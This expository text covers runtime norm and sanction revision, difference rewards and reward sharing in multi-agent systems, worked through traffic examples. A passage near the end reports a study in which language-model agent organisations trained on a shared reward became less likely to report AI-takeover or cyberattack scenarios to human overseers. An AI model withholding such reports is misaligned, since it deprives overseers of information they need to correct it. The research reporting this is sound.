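*Runtime Norm Revision using Bayesian Networks* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes such a loop for a simulation of Eichstädt, a German town with 450 streets and 1,200 junctions. The council wants short journeys and few accidents. It can tell self-driving cars, which make up a tenth of the traffic, to use an adaptive or a static navigation service, or let them choose their own routes. At junctions it can require adaptive traffic lights, fixed traffic lights or priority lanes, or leave drivers to give way to the right.

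That makes 12 possible sets of norms. The council can use a different set in each of four contexts (day or night, in normal or extreme weather), so there are 12⁴ = 20,736 configurations. The council imposes the norms directly, without fines, but the self-driving cars follow the prescribed routes only 80 per cent of the time.

The loop stores its experience in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones affect the probabilities of others. Each norm is a variable that can be obeyed, violated or disabled, and each objective is a variable that can be achieved or not. Arrows run from the contexts to the norms and objectives, and from the norms to the objectives. Monitoring data supply the probabilities.

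The loop waits until new data hardly change these probabilities. If the chance of achieving the objectives is then below a threshold set by the designer, it picks the context in which failure is most likely. It works out which combination of obeyed and violated norms is most probable when the objectives fail, and uses these rules to suggest revisions:

| What the data show | Suggested revision |
|---|---|
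| The objectives do better with the norm disabled | Disable or relax it |
| They do better when people violate the norm | Relax it |
| They do better when people obey, and failures mostly coincide with violations | Strengthen or alter it |
| They do better when people obey, but failures mostly coincide with obedience | Leave it alone or strengthen it |

*Relaxing* a norm means replacing it with one that permits more behaviour, and *strengthening* it means replacing it with one that permits less. Any other change, such as requiring fixed lights instead of adaptive ones, is an *alteration*.

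Suppose the bridge town has a rule that northbound drivers give way, and wants the average wait to stay below 60 seconds. It meets this target on 80 per cent of afternoons when drivers obey the rule, 30 per cent when they break it, and 50 per cent when the rule is suspended. If drivers break the rule on 40 afternoons in 100, the town meets its target on 60 (48 + 12), compared with 50 if it suspended the rule, so the rule is worth having. Drivers break the rule on 28 of the 40 afternoons when the town misses its target, so the town should strengthen or alter the rule. If drivers broke it on only 10 afternoons, the town would miss its target on 25, and drivers would have obeyed the rule on 18 of those. The town should then leave the rule alone or make it stricter.

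The network records correlations, which can mislead. In a traffic jam, everyone obeys the speed limit because nobody can break it. The loop might associate obedience with long journeys and relax the limit, although the jam caused both. Adding traffic density to the list of contexts would help, but a designer has to anticipate the need for it.

Dell'Anna and colleagues tested two versions of the loop. One applies the rules in the table to every active norm. The other also uses overall compliance to decide which norms to revise. The comparison methods did not use the data on norms and tried configurations close to the current one. To save time, the tests used only 84 configurations. The table shows the average number of steps each method took to find an acceptable configuration.

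| Method | 15 acceptable | 8 acceptable | 2 acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three uninformed searches | 11–18 | 19–24 | 69–89 |
| Rules applied to every norm | 3.0 | 11.9 | 64.9 |
| Rules plus overall compliance | 0.8 | 5.1 | 79.7 |

Learning about the norms helped a lot when there were several good configurations, but hardly at all when there were only two. Those two were unusually different from the rest, and every method tried nearby configurations first. Even the best configuration achieved the objectives only about 54 per cent of the time, so the loop could find the best available rules and still not solve the town's traffic problems.

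The network also grows quickly. Ten norms with three values each have 59,049 combinations in every context, most of which would rarely or never occur in the town.

### Fines as prices

Most real councils fine people for breaking rules and let them choose whether to comply. *Runtime Revision of Sanctions in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2020) adapts the loop to this case. The loop keeps the norms fixed and changes the fines, using an estimate of the most each type of driver would pay to break each norm.

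Suppose speeding is worth €60 to a driver. If the fine is €20, the driver speeds, pays the fine, and is still €40 better off. If the fine is €100, speeding would lose the driver €40, so the driver keeps to the limit. This assumes, as the study does, that the town catches every speeder. If it caught only half of them, a €100 fine would amount to €50 on average, so the driver would speed again.

Now suppose a quarter of drivers would pay up to €60 to speed, another quarter would pay up to €30, and the rest would pay nothing. A fine of €20 leaves at most half of them speeding, a fine of €50 at most a quarter, and a fine of €100 none. The first two figures are upper limits because a driver willing to pay may be stuck behind a lorry.

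Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that a norm can be useless or even harmful when everybody obeys it, so a council that set every fine high enough to deter everyone might not meet its objectives. They say that a norm has *positive synergy* with the objectives if the system is more likely to achieve them when people obey it, and *negative synergy* if the system is more likely to achieve them when people don't. If a norm has negative synergy, the loop revises it to increase violations, usually by lowering the fine.

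The test used a simulated two-lane ring road with 40 or 80 cars and sometimes an obstacle. The objectives were to keep lap times below two and a half times the theoretical minimum and to limit the number of cars at a standstill. One norm set a speed limit and the other a minimum distance between cars. The fine for breaking each norm could be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Some drivers would pay up to 2 to break a norm, some up to 1, and others nothing.

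The loop set both fines separately for each of two contexts, which gives 16² = 256 possible settings. The 12 experiments combined three mixtures of drivers with four pairs of norms. In each experiment, the researchers started every strategy from each of the 256 settings.

### Six ways to choose the next fine

The six strategies differ in how they decide which violations to increase or reduce. The table shows how many revisions each needed on average to reach an acceptable setting. The first column of results averages ten experiments in which at least six settings were acceptable, and the other two columns show the hardest experiments.

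| Strategy | What it does | Ten easier experiments | 4 acceptable settings | 3 acceptable settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive synergy | Asks of each norm separately whether obedience or violation is better | 3.6 | 33.4 | 20.6 |
| Combined synergy | Finds the best combination of obeyed and violated norms | 4.5 | 28.0 | 38.4 |
| Synergy plus explanation | Also checks which norms people usually violate when the objectives fail | 4.2 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
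| State-based | Also considers overall compliance, and revises only some norms at a time | 3.9 | 10.4 | 32.8 |
| Naive sensitivity | Calculates how far violations of each norm must change if the others stay the same | 4.8 | 36.6 | 52.3 |
| Joint sensitivity | Calculates the necessary changes for all norms together | 5.4 | 8.0 | 12.2 |
| Random search (calculated) | Tries new settings in random order | 11.2 | 50.4 | 63.3 |

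The bridge example shows how the sensitivity strategies work. The town meets its target 80 per cent of the time when drivers obey and 30 per cent when they don't, so each percentage-point drop in violations raises its chance of success by half a point. To raise that chance from 60 to 70 per cent, the town has to cut violations from 40 to 20 per cent.

With two norms, naive sensitivity calculates how far each would have to change to close the whole gap by itself, then changes both, which can overshoot badly. Joint sensitivity accounts for both changes together. It was the slowest strategy in the easier experiments, where a rough indication of whether to raise or lower a fine was enough, but by far the most reliable when only three or four settings would meet the objective.

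Dell'Anna and colleagues state that random search would explore 98.8 per cent of the settings on average in the hardest experiment, but that is roughly the worst case. If three of the 256 settings are acceptable, a random search that never repeats a setting tries 64 on average, or a quarter of them. Compared with that average, joint sensitivity was about five times as fast and naive sensitivity was only slightly faster.

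The standard for "acceptable" also varied between experiments. In some, the system had to achieve the objectives 99 per cent of the time, and in one only 50 per cent.

### When the town misjudges what drivers would pay

The ring-road loop has exact figures for what each type of driver would pay. A real town would have to estimate them, using the kinds of method described earlier for choosing among payoffs that fit, and any errors in the estimates would lead to errors in its fines.

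Suppose the town thinks speeding is worth €60 to a driver when it is really worth €120. The driver then still gains by speeding, even after paying the €100 fine that was meant to deter it. An error of this size is quite possible because, under quantal response, a driver who chooses carefully and has little at stake behaves exactly like one who chooses carelessly and has twice as much at stake.

Monitoring can correct some of these mistakes. If the town sees that drivers still speed at €100, it can try another fine. But the ring-road loop includes fines only up to one unit above the town's estimate of the most anyone would pay. A town that estimated this amount at €60 would never try more than €61, and could keep revising forever without deterring the driver who would pay €120.

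Overestimating what agents would pay to break a norm causes problems when the objective requires some violations. Suppose traffic flows best if a few drivers break the minimum-distance rule. The town sets the fine at €50 because it estimates that a few drivers would pay up to €60 to break the rule. If those drivers would pay only €30, nobody breaks it and traffic flows less well than it could.

Accurate estimates don't guarantee a good choice either, because they give only an upper limit on violations. Dell'Anna and colleagues describe a norm that 30 per cent of people break when there is no fine, although the system's objectives are best met when about 10 per cent do. A fine of 2 would reduce violations to that level, even though more than 30 per cent of people would be willing to pay it. The loop's estimates don't show that most of them would comply anyway, so it sets the fine at 4, which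 nobody would pay. The error becomes apparent only after further revisions.

The researchers suggest treating uncertain estimates as predictions and refining them as violations come in. They also assume that preferences stay the same. If drivers' preferences change, a fine that failed last year may work this year, but the loop never returns to a rejected setting while it still has untested ones.

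### Writing prohibitions from records of journeys

*Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* (Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to learn directly from records of what people did, without estimating their preferences. It covers prohibitions that have a condition, a forbidden state and a deadline. For example, a car that enters the second kilometre of a motorway may not exceed 70 km/h at any point before it reaches the seventh.

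Each record describes one vehicle's journey. A person or another program labels it good or bad for the objective, and the revision program doesn't need the criteria used. This is useful because objectives and norms often concern different things, as when a council cares about emissions but can regulate only speed.

The program treats a norm as a way of sorting journeys. Ideally, every bad journey would break the rule and every good one would comply. Deciding whether such a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so the program looks for a more accurate rule instead of a perfect one. It can change the three parts as follows:

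| Revision | Condition | Forbidden state | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken | Applies in fewer situations | Covers fewer states | Arrives in more situations |
| Strengthen | Applies in more situations | Covers more states | Arrives in fewer situations |

An alteration can combine changes from both rows. Raising the limit from 70 to 80 weakens the example rule, and extending the rule to lorries strengthens it. The program builds new conditions, limits and deadlines from facts in the recorded journeys, lists candidate rules, and picks the one that classifies the journeys most accurately.

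The researchers ran 100 simulations of a ten-kilometre stretch of motorway, each with 1,500 vehicles and a randomly chosen speed rule. Three-quarters of drivers followed the rule and the rest ignored it. A journey counted as good if it took less than 450 seconds and the vehicle's carbon dioxide emissions stayed below 100 grams per second throughout.

| Revision | Accuracy of best candidate | Accuracy of a random candidate |
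|---|---|---|
| None (original rule) | 54% | – |
| Weaken | 56% | 52% |
| Strengthen | 75% | 51% |
| Alter | 78% | 51% |

The original rules were mostly too lax. About 47 per cent of journeys were bad, but only 7 per cent broke the rule, so weakening it could achieve little. A rule that prohibited nothing would have classified almost 53 per cent of journeys correctly. Altering the rules reduced the share of bad but permitted journeys from 44 to 18 per cent, while the share of good but prohibited journeys rose only from 3 to 4 per cent.

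These figures measure how well a rule sorts the journeys that the program used to choose it, not what happens to traffic once drivers respond to the rule. A rule can also sort journeys well for a bad reason. Lorries in the simulation can emit up to 120 grams per second, so a rule might score well by forbidding them to drive at an ordinary speed.

Labelling journeys one at a time also means that if one driver causes a jam, everyone behind has a slow journey and gets a bad label, whatever they did. Dell'Anna and colleagues leave to later work any objectives that depend on groups of vehicles.

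Revising several norms separately can also make their combined result worse. In the paper's example with four journeys and two norms, one norm sorts two journeys correctly after revision instead of one, and the other still sorts two correctly. But the number of journeys that both norms sort correctly falls from one to none. If both norms matter, the program has to evaluate them together.

### A program that chooses how people judge each other

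Institutions can influence behaviour directly, through fines and prohibitions. They can also try to change how people judge one another, so that people change their behaviour to keep a good reputation. *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability* (Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos, 2026) reports work in progress on a program that learns to do this.

In a simulated population of 100, people meet in pairs, and one can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other 10. Each person's strategy is to always help, never help, or help only people with a good reputation. A reputation norm determines whether someone gets a good or bad reputation for helping a good person, refusing a good person, helping a bad person or refusing a bad person. Each of these four cases has two possible outcomes, so there are 2⁴ = 16 norms. They include image scoring, which ignores the recipient's reputation,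 and stern judging, which takes it into account.

At each step, the program takes *L* interactions as input and picks a norm for the whole population. At most one person then changes strategy, usually by copying someone else, and more successful strategies are more likely to spread. The program's reward is the level of cooperation. After training the program for two million steps, the researchers tested it starting from each of the 5,151 ways to divide 100 people among the three strategies.

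With *L* = 1, the program achieved about as much cooperation as picking a norm at random each step. With *L* = 1,000, it could lead the population to cooperate from many more starting points, and it adapted its norms more closely to the mix of strategies. But it still did worse than keeping image scoring or stern judging throughout.

That is a serious problem for this kind of controller, since a council could get more cooperation by choosing a good rule and keeping it, if it knew which rule was good. Stern judging does well here partly because everyone agrees about reputations, and the simulations of language-model judges described earlier suggest that it can fail when agents disagree.

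Some of the program's difficulties come from how the researchers set up the problem. The program has no memory of earlier steps, so with *L* = 1 it chooses a rule for 100 people based on a single act. The formula for its observations also leaves out a valuable clue, the link between reputation and helping. It multiplies the overall rate of helping by the share of people with good reputations, as if nobody considered reputation when deciding whom to help. If half the population have good reputations and everyone helps only those people, a real observer would never see anyone help a person with a bad reputation, but under the formula such acts make up a quarter of the observations.

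Training was also difficult because the population often got stuck near universal defection. The program then had little other behavior to learn from for a long time, which led to catastrophic forgetting, the problem suspected in the Classifier Norm Model. Training on several simulated populations at once generally helped, but a real institution has only one population to learn from.

### Where no norm can help

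The population always ended up defecting when nearly everyone started out either always helping or never helping, however the researchers had trained the program. Suppose half the people always help and half never do. Everyone receives help half the time, which is worth 5 on average, but those who help also give up 1, leaving them with 4. The norm can change who has a good reputation, but neither group considers reputation when deciding whether to help, so the payoffs stay the same. People copy the defectors because they do better, and cooperation disappears.

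Suppose a share *d* of the population helps only people with a good reputation. Under a norm that gives helpers a good reputation and defectors a bad one, someone who always helps gains 10*d* − 1 compared with someone who never does. Ignoring mistakes, helping has the higher payoff only if *d* is above 10 per cent. People who experiment may start acting on reputation by chance, but helping can spread only if enough of them do so before the others copy the defectors.

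A council in this position would need another tool, such as a fine for refusing to help. But it might not recognise its position, because the program could record help half the time whether people ignore reputation or rely on it. The same norm would affect these two populations very differently.

### Delay, adaptation and useful violations

People take time to respond to a new rule, so a controller that evaluates the rule too soon is partly measuring the effects of the old one. Suppose drivers take four weeks to respond to a fine, and the town raises it by €10 a week until speeding stops. If €60 would be enough, the fine will have reached €100 before the town notices. The Eichstädt loop reduces this problem by waiting for its probabilities to settle, but this slows it down. If each revision needs a month of data, the 12 revisions that joint sensitivity needed in the hardest ring-road experiment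 would take a year.

In the reputation study, the delay also affects learning. At most one person in 100 changes strategy at each step, so if a good norm were introduced when everyone defects, it would take at least 50 steps for half of them to start cooperating. For most of that time, the program receives little reward for choosing the right norm.

Incomplete monitoring can make a norm look less useful than it is. In the bridge example, drivers obey on 60 afternoons in 100 and break the rule on 40. If the town misses half of the violations, it records 80 afternoons of obedience. It meets its target on 54 of these, 48 when drivers obeyed and 6 when it missed a violation. The town therefore calculates that obedience succeeds 67.5 per cent of the time, when the true rate is 80 per cent. The Eichstädt and ring-road loops avoid this error only because their designers assume perfect monitoring.

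The people a controller regulates may also adapt to it. Dell'Anna and colleagues suggest that agents could declare their preferences before entering a system. A driver willing to pay €60 to speed would then have a reason to declare only €20. If enough drivers did this, the town might set the fine at €21, believing that would deter them, and each could speed and still be €39 better off. The ring-road loop does not guard against this kind of deception, which the poacher also uses in the ranger example.

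Control is also difficult when breaking a norm helps the system. If a town wants a quarter of drivers to ignore a limit, the limit is no longer much of a norm, because the town doesn't really disapprove of breaking it. An engineer might still see no problem in lowering the fine until that many drivers break the limit.

The fine also determines which drivers break the rule. In the ring-road experiments with equal numbers of each type of driver, a fine of 2 leaves only the "BraveRich" type willing to pay. If lap times improved as a result, the loop would accept that fine regardless of which drivers had gained from it.

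## Weighing individual goals against system-level objectives

A fine that shortens the average journey can leave some drivers with longer ones. A council that wants to reduce the average therefore has to decide how far it may override what each driver wants.

### Ten drivers and two roads

Ten drivers make the same trip every morning. Road A takes as many minutes as it has cars. Road B always takes 10.5 minutes.

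A driver who cares only about their own journey will choose A whatever the others do, because A can't take longer than 10 minutes. So all ten choose A, and their journeys take 100 minutes in total. If *n* drivers use A, the total is *n*² + 10.5(10 − *n*).

| Cars on A | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total minutes | 105 | 82.5 | 79 | 77.5 | 78 | 85 | 100 |

The lowest total travel time is 77.5 minutes, with five cars on each road. The *n*th car to join A adds 2*n* − 1 minutes to the total time spent there, because its own journey takes *n* minutes and it delays each of the other *n* − 1 cars by one minute. The fifth car adds 9 minutes, which is less than the 10.5 it would spend on B, but the sixth would add 11.

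Now suppose the town charges each driver on A for the delay they impose on others, and drivers treat the charge as equivalent to lost time. With *n* cars on A, each driver there spends *n* minutes travelling and pays a charge equivalent to *n* − 1 minutes. Five drivers will use A, each losing the equivalent of 9 minutes. A sixth would lose the equivalent of 11 minutes and so prefers B.

Without the charge, each driver tried to reduce one part of the total, but the total was still 22.5 minutes too high. Wolpert and Tumer (2011) warn in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* that individual goals may conflict with the system's objective even when they add up to it. In their example, six travellers split evenly between two routes, and each has a cost of 83. After the town builds a short link between the routes, each traveller picks the lowest-cost path and everyone's cost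 rises to 92.

### Four designs

A charge is one of four broad ways to bring individual choices closer to a system-level objective.

| Design | What it changes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned rewards | The agents' own goals | The designer builds the agents and can calculate each one's effect |
| Norms, fines and charges | The consequences of an action | Someone notices violations and knows roughly what agents would pay |
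| Reward transfers | Who receives the payoffs | Agents share a currency and can make binding agreements |
| Concern for others | How much agents value others' payoffs | Agents know those payoffs and go on caring when it costs them something |

The first design suits machines better than people. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer compare designers with antitrust regulators, who have to add incentives to goals that firms already have. The designer of an artificial system can choose the agents' whole "psychology" and doesn't need auctions or similar devices to make them answer honestly.

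Concern for others can sustain cooperation, as it did among Bayesian Reciprocators, but an agent can't weigh payoffs it doesn't know. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) reports that agents that gave rewards to one another did worse in three games than agents trained to maximise the group's reward. It attributes this partly to the group-reward agents having access to everyone's reward function.

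### Showing each agent its own effect

Suppose the ten cars drive themselves and the town can write their reward functions. Wolpert and Tumer set two requirements for such a reward. It must make the system *factored*, meaning that when one agent alone changes its action, its private reward rises if and only if the system's objective does. It must also be *learnable*, meaning that it should depend strongly on the agent's own action and only weakly on everyone else's, so that the agent can tell what difference its action made.

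A car's own travel time isn't factored, because a car can shorten its own trip while increasing the total travel time of all cars. If nine cars are on A and the tenth joins them, it saves itself half a minute but adds 8.5 minutes to the total.

Giving every car the same reward, based on total travel time, solves that problem but can make learning very slow. Suppose the total covers the whole town and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 100 minutes. A car that leaves a full road A for B reduces the total by 8.5 minutes. The car would have to try each road for about 1,100 days before this difference was twice its standard error.

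The *difference reward* removes most of that noise. Let *G* be the system's objective, *z* everyone's actions, and *z*₋ᵢ the same actions with agent *i* removed. The reward is

*D*ᵢ(*z*) = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ).

The second term is the same whatever agent *i* does. If the agent changes its action and turns *z* into *z*′, its reward therefore changes by

*D*ᵢ(*z*′) − *D*ᵢ(*z*) = *G*(*z*′) − *G*(*z*),

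which is exactly the change in the system's objective, so the system is factored. Traffic that the car doesn't affect appears in both terms of *D*ᵢ and cancels out, which makes the reward easier to learn from.

On the two roads, *G* is minus the total travel time. For a car on A,

*D*ᵢ = −[*n*² + 10.5(10 − *n*)] + [(*n* − 1)² + 10.5(10 − *n*)] = −(2*n* − 1),

and for a car on B it is −10.5. These are the same costs that drivers faced under the charge, although no money changes hands. Wolpert and Tumer describe tolls as a special case of replacing an agent's goal with a new one.

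The calculation removes the car but keeps everyone else's actions fixed, so the designer doesn't have to predict how other drivers would respond to its absence. The calculation becomes harder when actions have later effects, because the designer must also remove whatever the agent's action influenced. If the designer estimates that influence poorly, the system is only roughly factored.

### How well it works

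Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, tested these rewards on 100 agents. Each agent controlled one faulty measuring device and decided whether to include it in a set whose errors should cancel out. Agents rewarded with the system's objective, *G*, had difficulty learning. The best reward subtracted the average of *G* over the agent's possible actions, instead of the value of *G* without the agent. With 1,000 agents, this variant did up to 20 times better than a simple search. The version that fixes the agent's action at one default value is easier to calculate, but it gained no more from the extra devices than random selection did.

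In the routing study, Wolpert and Tumer simulated networks of five to 18 routers. When every router sent its traffic by the lowest-cost path, the average cost per packet was up to 32 per cent higher than when routers learned from a difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer present this as the learning routers outperforming routers that had more information. In the main tests, however, a version of the algorithm with full knowledge of the network made some of the learning routers' decisions. Without this help, the learning routers did about as well as the lowest-cost-path routers in one network and worse in another. The results are good evidence for the reward but weaker evidence that simple learners can learn to maximise it.

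### Teams that learn from one shared reward

Recent work with language models casts some doubt on whether each agent needs its own reward. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to run organisations in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists. All the agents got the same credit for the organisation's result, however much each had contributed. During training, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0 per cent as a full organisation and 23.8 per cent as a single agent. Much of an organisation's advantage over a single agent comes from doing more work, since a single agent that could write as much as the whole organisation recovered about four-fifths of the gain across benchmarks.

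*s³* (2026) describes a way to make a shared reward less noisy. Eight teams attempt the same problem, and each team's members learn from the difference between their team's reward and the average. This removes the effect of the problem's difficulty, much as the difference reward removes the effect of traffic elsewhere. An idle member of a successful team still gets full credit, but training will discourage idleness if it is more common in the teams that fail.

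By contrast, *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) adds a reward for each agent's marginal contribution, because a shared reward can't distinguish one agent's work from another's. The results from *Avalon-M1* show that a small team can manage without these individual rewards. Its nine agents are also copies of one model, so what one learns improves them all. A thousand cars with separate owners and software would not have that advantage.

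### How much agents have to share

When nobody can rewrite the agents' goals, the agents may be able to change their own incentives by agreeing to share what they earn. In *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) calculate the least that the agents must share. They define a *social dilemma* as a game in which cooperating always raises the total payoff, each player can gain by defecting, and everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The dilemma is resolved when cooperating is each player's best choice whatever the others do.

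In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 1 by defecting and gives the other player 3 by cooperating. Suppose each player keeps a share *s* of their payoff and gives the rest to the other. Defecting now gains a player only *s*, while cooperating brings back 3(1 − *s*) from the other player's winnings. Cooperation is better if

3(1 − *s*) > *s*, or *s* < 3/4.

The table shows the first player's payoff before and after an agreement to keep 70 per cent.

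| First player, second player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 2.8 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 1.2 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 |

If both cooperate, each gives 0.9 and receives 0.9, so the agreement changes their behaviour without leaving either of them poorer.

Larger groups may have to share much more. If each player's cooperation benefits everyone else equally, with the same total gain of 3, three players can each keep at most 60 per cent of their payoffs, and ten players only 25 per cent. The limit stays at 75 per cent if each player's cooperation helps just one neighbour and that neighbour's transfers go to the player who helped. An agreement that ignores who affects whom makes players transfer payoffs to others who have no influence on them.

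In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) looked for the same threshold in games that last many steps, using learning agents first trained to be selfish. In one seven-player game, the total payoff averaged 295 when agents kept a third of their own rewards and 540 when they kept 29 per cent. Sharing more brought no further gain. The exact threshold is uncertain because there were only five training runs per setting, but a small change in sharing can evidently have a large effect.

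The two roads aren't a social dilemma by this definition, because taking B makes the total worse once fewer than five other drivers are on A. Sharing can still help. If each driver bore a share *s* of their own travel time and the other drivers split the rest equally, five on each road would be an equilibrium when *s* was just under 11 per cent. But the agreement wouldn't determine which five drivers should take A. Willis and colleagues discuss a similar game, in which the players need either a shared signal or an unequal agreement to determine who should defect.

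### A price or a limit

So far the town has had one objective. Suppose road A passes a school, and the town also wants fewer cars there. It can minimise a weighted sum of travel time and the number of cars on road A, or it can minimise travel time subject to a limit on that number.

With a weighted sum, the town might count each car passing the school as four minutes of travel. It then minimises total minutes + 4*n*, which puts three cars on A. A hard limit of three cars gives the same answer.

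The two rules disagree when roadworks raise the time on B to 20 minutes. Under the weighted sum, eight cars go past the school, and the total travel time is 104 minutes. The limit still allows only three, which raises the total to 149 minutes. If the town's concern is noise, it may reasonably accept more of it to save 45 minutes. But if three cars are as many as the crossing can safely handle, the weighted sum is the wrong rule, because it lets shorter travel times make up for unsafe traffic.

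Hard limits have their own problems. If B closes completely, no arrangement can get everyone to their jobs without exceeding the limit, and the rule gives no way to choose the least bad violation. A limit also gives the town no reason to reduce the number of cars from three to two.

Weighted sums can rule out reasonable compromises. Suppose one plan takes 60 minutes and sends ten cars past the school, another takes 100 minutes and sends none, and a third takes 85 minutes and sends five. The third plan beats the first only if each car counts for more than five minutes, and it beats the second only if each car counts for less than three. No weight makes the third plan the best, but choosing the fastest plan that sends at most five cars past the school would select it.

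*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates each agent's contribution to each team objective separately, then combines these contributions according to a preference. A designer can therefore see, for example, that a car saved travel time but added to the traffic at a school, though someone still has to decide how much each effect matters.

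### Gates and tolls

The town could enforce a limit of five cars on A with a gate that closes after the fifth (regimentation) or with the charge, which works like a sanction. Both give a total of 77.5 minutes when drivers behave as expected, but they differ in who decides about exceptions.

Suppose the sixth driver to arrive is late for an operation. The gate sends them to B unless its designer anticipated such an exception. Under the charge, they can pay the equivalent of five minutes to take A and arrive 4.5 minutes sooner. The driver decides whether the trip is urgent enough to pay, so the town doesn't need to know about the operation.

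The main argument for sanctions over regimentation is that sanctions leave the agent free to judge when breaking the rule is worth it. Willis and colleagues describe norms as soft constraints for the same reason. This argument is weaker when a mistake does permanent damage. If road A crosses a bridge that can carry only five cars, a fine after the collapse is useless. Regimentation, such as a barrier at the bridge, also works without any estimate of what drivers would pay.

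A sanction such as a toll can remove a choice in practice while formally preserving it. A toll keeps a driver who can't afford it off the road, just as a closed gate would. How much autonomy a toll preserves therefore depends on how much money people have.

Rewriting an agent's reward interferes more deeply than either. A driver stopped at the gate still wants to go through and can campaign to have it removed, whereas training a car on the difference reward replaces the goal itself. This hardly matters for a router, but it matters more for a car whose owner wants to get home and finds that it has taken the slower road for other people's benefit.

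### Who loses when the total improves

Before the town introduced the charge, every driver's journey took 10 minutes. Afterwards, a journey on A took the equivalent of 9 minutes, counting the charge, and a journey on B took 10.5 minutes. Total travel time fell by more than a fifth, but half the drivers, those on B, were worse off.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed judging a society by how well its worst-off members do. By that standard, if we count only travel time, the town should leave the drivers alone, because the longest journey is 10 minutes when everyone takes A and 10.5 minutes in any other arrangement. Willis and colleagues note that changing the welfare measure in this way also changes which games count as social dilemmas, and the prisoner's dilemma is no longer one of them.

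The town can answer this objection by sharing the money among all the drivers. The five drivers on A pay charges worth a total of 20 minutes. If every driver gets back the equivalent of two minutes, whichever road they take, the cost falls to 7 on A and 8.5 on B, and everyone does better than before. No one can tell from the total whether these refunds were made, so a council that reports the total should also report the range.

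### Adding up payoffs that have no common unit

Refunds work here because minutes and money are easy to compare. Payoffs inferred from behaviour usually have no common scale.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the highest total is 6, when both players cooperate. If the first player's payoffs are multiplied by four, both players behave as before, but the first player now gives up 4 by cooperating, while the second still gains only 3. The total is now highest when the first player defects and the second cooperates, at 16 compared with 15 for mutual cooperation. Which player should make a sacrifice to maximize the total therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of unit.

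The scale used to measure payoffs can also affect which player transfers payoff to the other. Willis and colleagues multiply one player's payoffs by three, so that mutual cooperation gives that player 9 and the other 3. Their smallest sufficient transfer leaves both with 6. This seems fair if the first player really gains three times as much, but if the factor of three came from the method of measurement, there is no reason for the transfer.

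One remedy is to measure everything in money. The transfer method requires a currency that all players value equally, but few real currencies meet that condition. A €5 charge matters more to a poor driver than to a rich one, so the drivers left on A may be the richest rather than those in the greatest hurry.

In their 1999 survey, Wolpert and Tumer suggest rescaling each agent's payoff to the share of its possible actions that would have done no better. This puts every agent on a scale from 0 to 1. But a driver who picks the better of two roads scores 1 whether that saves a second or an hour, so the rescaled payoffs can't be used to tell whose loss is larger.

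The town could avoid comparisons by making only changes that leave nobody worse off by their own standards. The charge with refunds satisfies this rule if all ten drivers value their time at the same rate. The rule is safe but very restrictive, because it lets any driver block a change that would greatly help the other nine.

### Objectives met in unwanted ways

Even an objective measured in minutes can be flawed. Total travel time would be lowest, at zero, if everyone in the town stayed at home. A car that learns from the difference reward gets −9 for using A with four others, −10.5 for using B, and 0 for staying in the garage. The car is fully aligned with the objective, but the objective doesn't count the benefit of making the trip.

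*Avalon-M1* may be a less obvious case. Zarov and colleagues tested whether training on a shared reward made their organisations less safe. The agents almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. But in two of three scenarios, one about an AI takeover and one about a cyberattack, they became less likely to report the problem to human overseers. In the third, about a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, though their experiments don't isolate the cause.

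*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) argues that good behaviour by each component doesn't guarantee a good result for the system, so someone also has to assess the effects at system level. In the reporting scenarios, a check on whether individual agents refused harmful actions would have found almost nothing wrong.

Designers can add what an objective left out, but only once someone has noticed it is missing. The town could count the value of each trip, and Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding reports to outsiders. Hard limits on the most serious harms, and measurements that don't feed into the reward, give some protection against gaps nobody has noticed yet.

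### Who chooses the objective

Wolpert and Tumer point out that a human economy has no objective of its own. An observer can decide to judge it by average national income, but that standard comes from outside, as does the standard of total travel time for the town. Even if people obey a standard, they may not accept it, since groups can sustain norms that no member prefers.

Letting people choose whether to sign a contract does not fully avoid the problem. Willis and colleagues design their transfers for voluntary agreements, but they recognise that some players will have reason to refuse. In a game of chicken, a driver who expects the other to swerve can get 4 by going straight, but only 3 under the agreement. A contract can also harm people who have no say in it, as when firms successfully cooperate to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

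Agents that reject an objective can also undermine it. Suppose all ten self-driving cars follow the difference reward, and five of them use B. An owner whose car uses B can replace its software with a selfish program and get to work in 6 minutes instead of 10.5. If every owner installs the selfish program, all ten cars end up on A again. To keep the reward in place, the town needs the owners' consent or a charge that applies to everyone.

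A vote would give the objective more authority, though its result may depend on when people vote. Under the charge without refunds, drivers who think they are equally likely to end up on either road expect an average cost of 9.75 instead of 10, so all ten have reason to vote for it. A year later, the five who always end up on B have reason to vote for its repeal.
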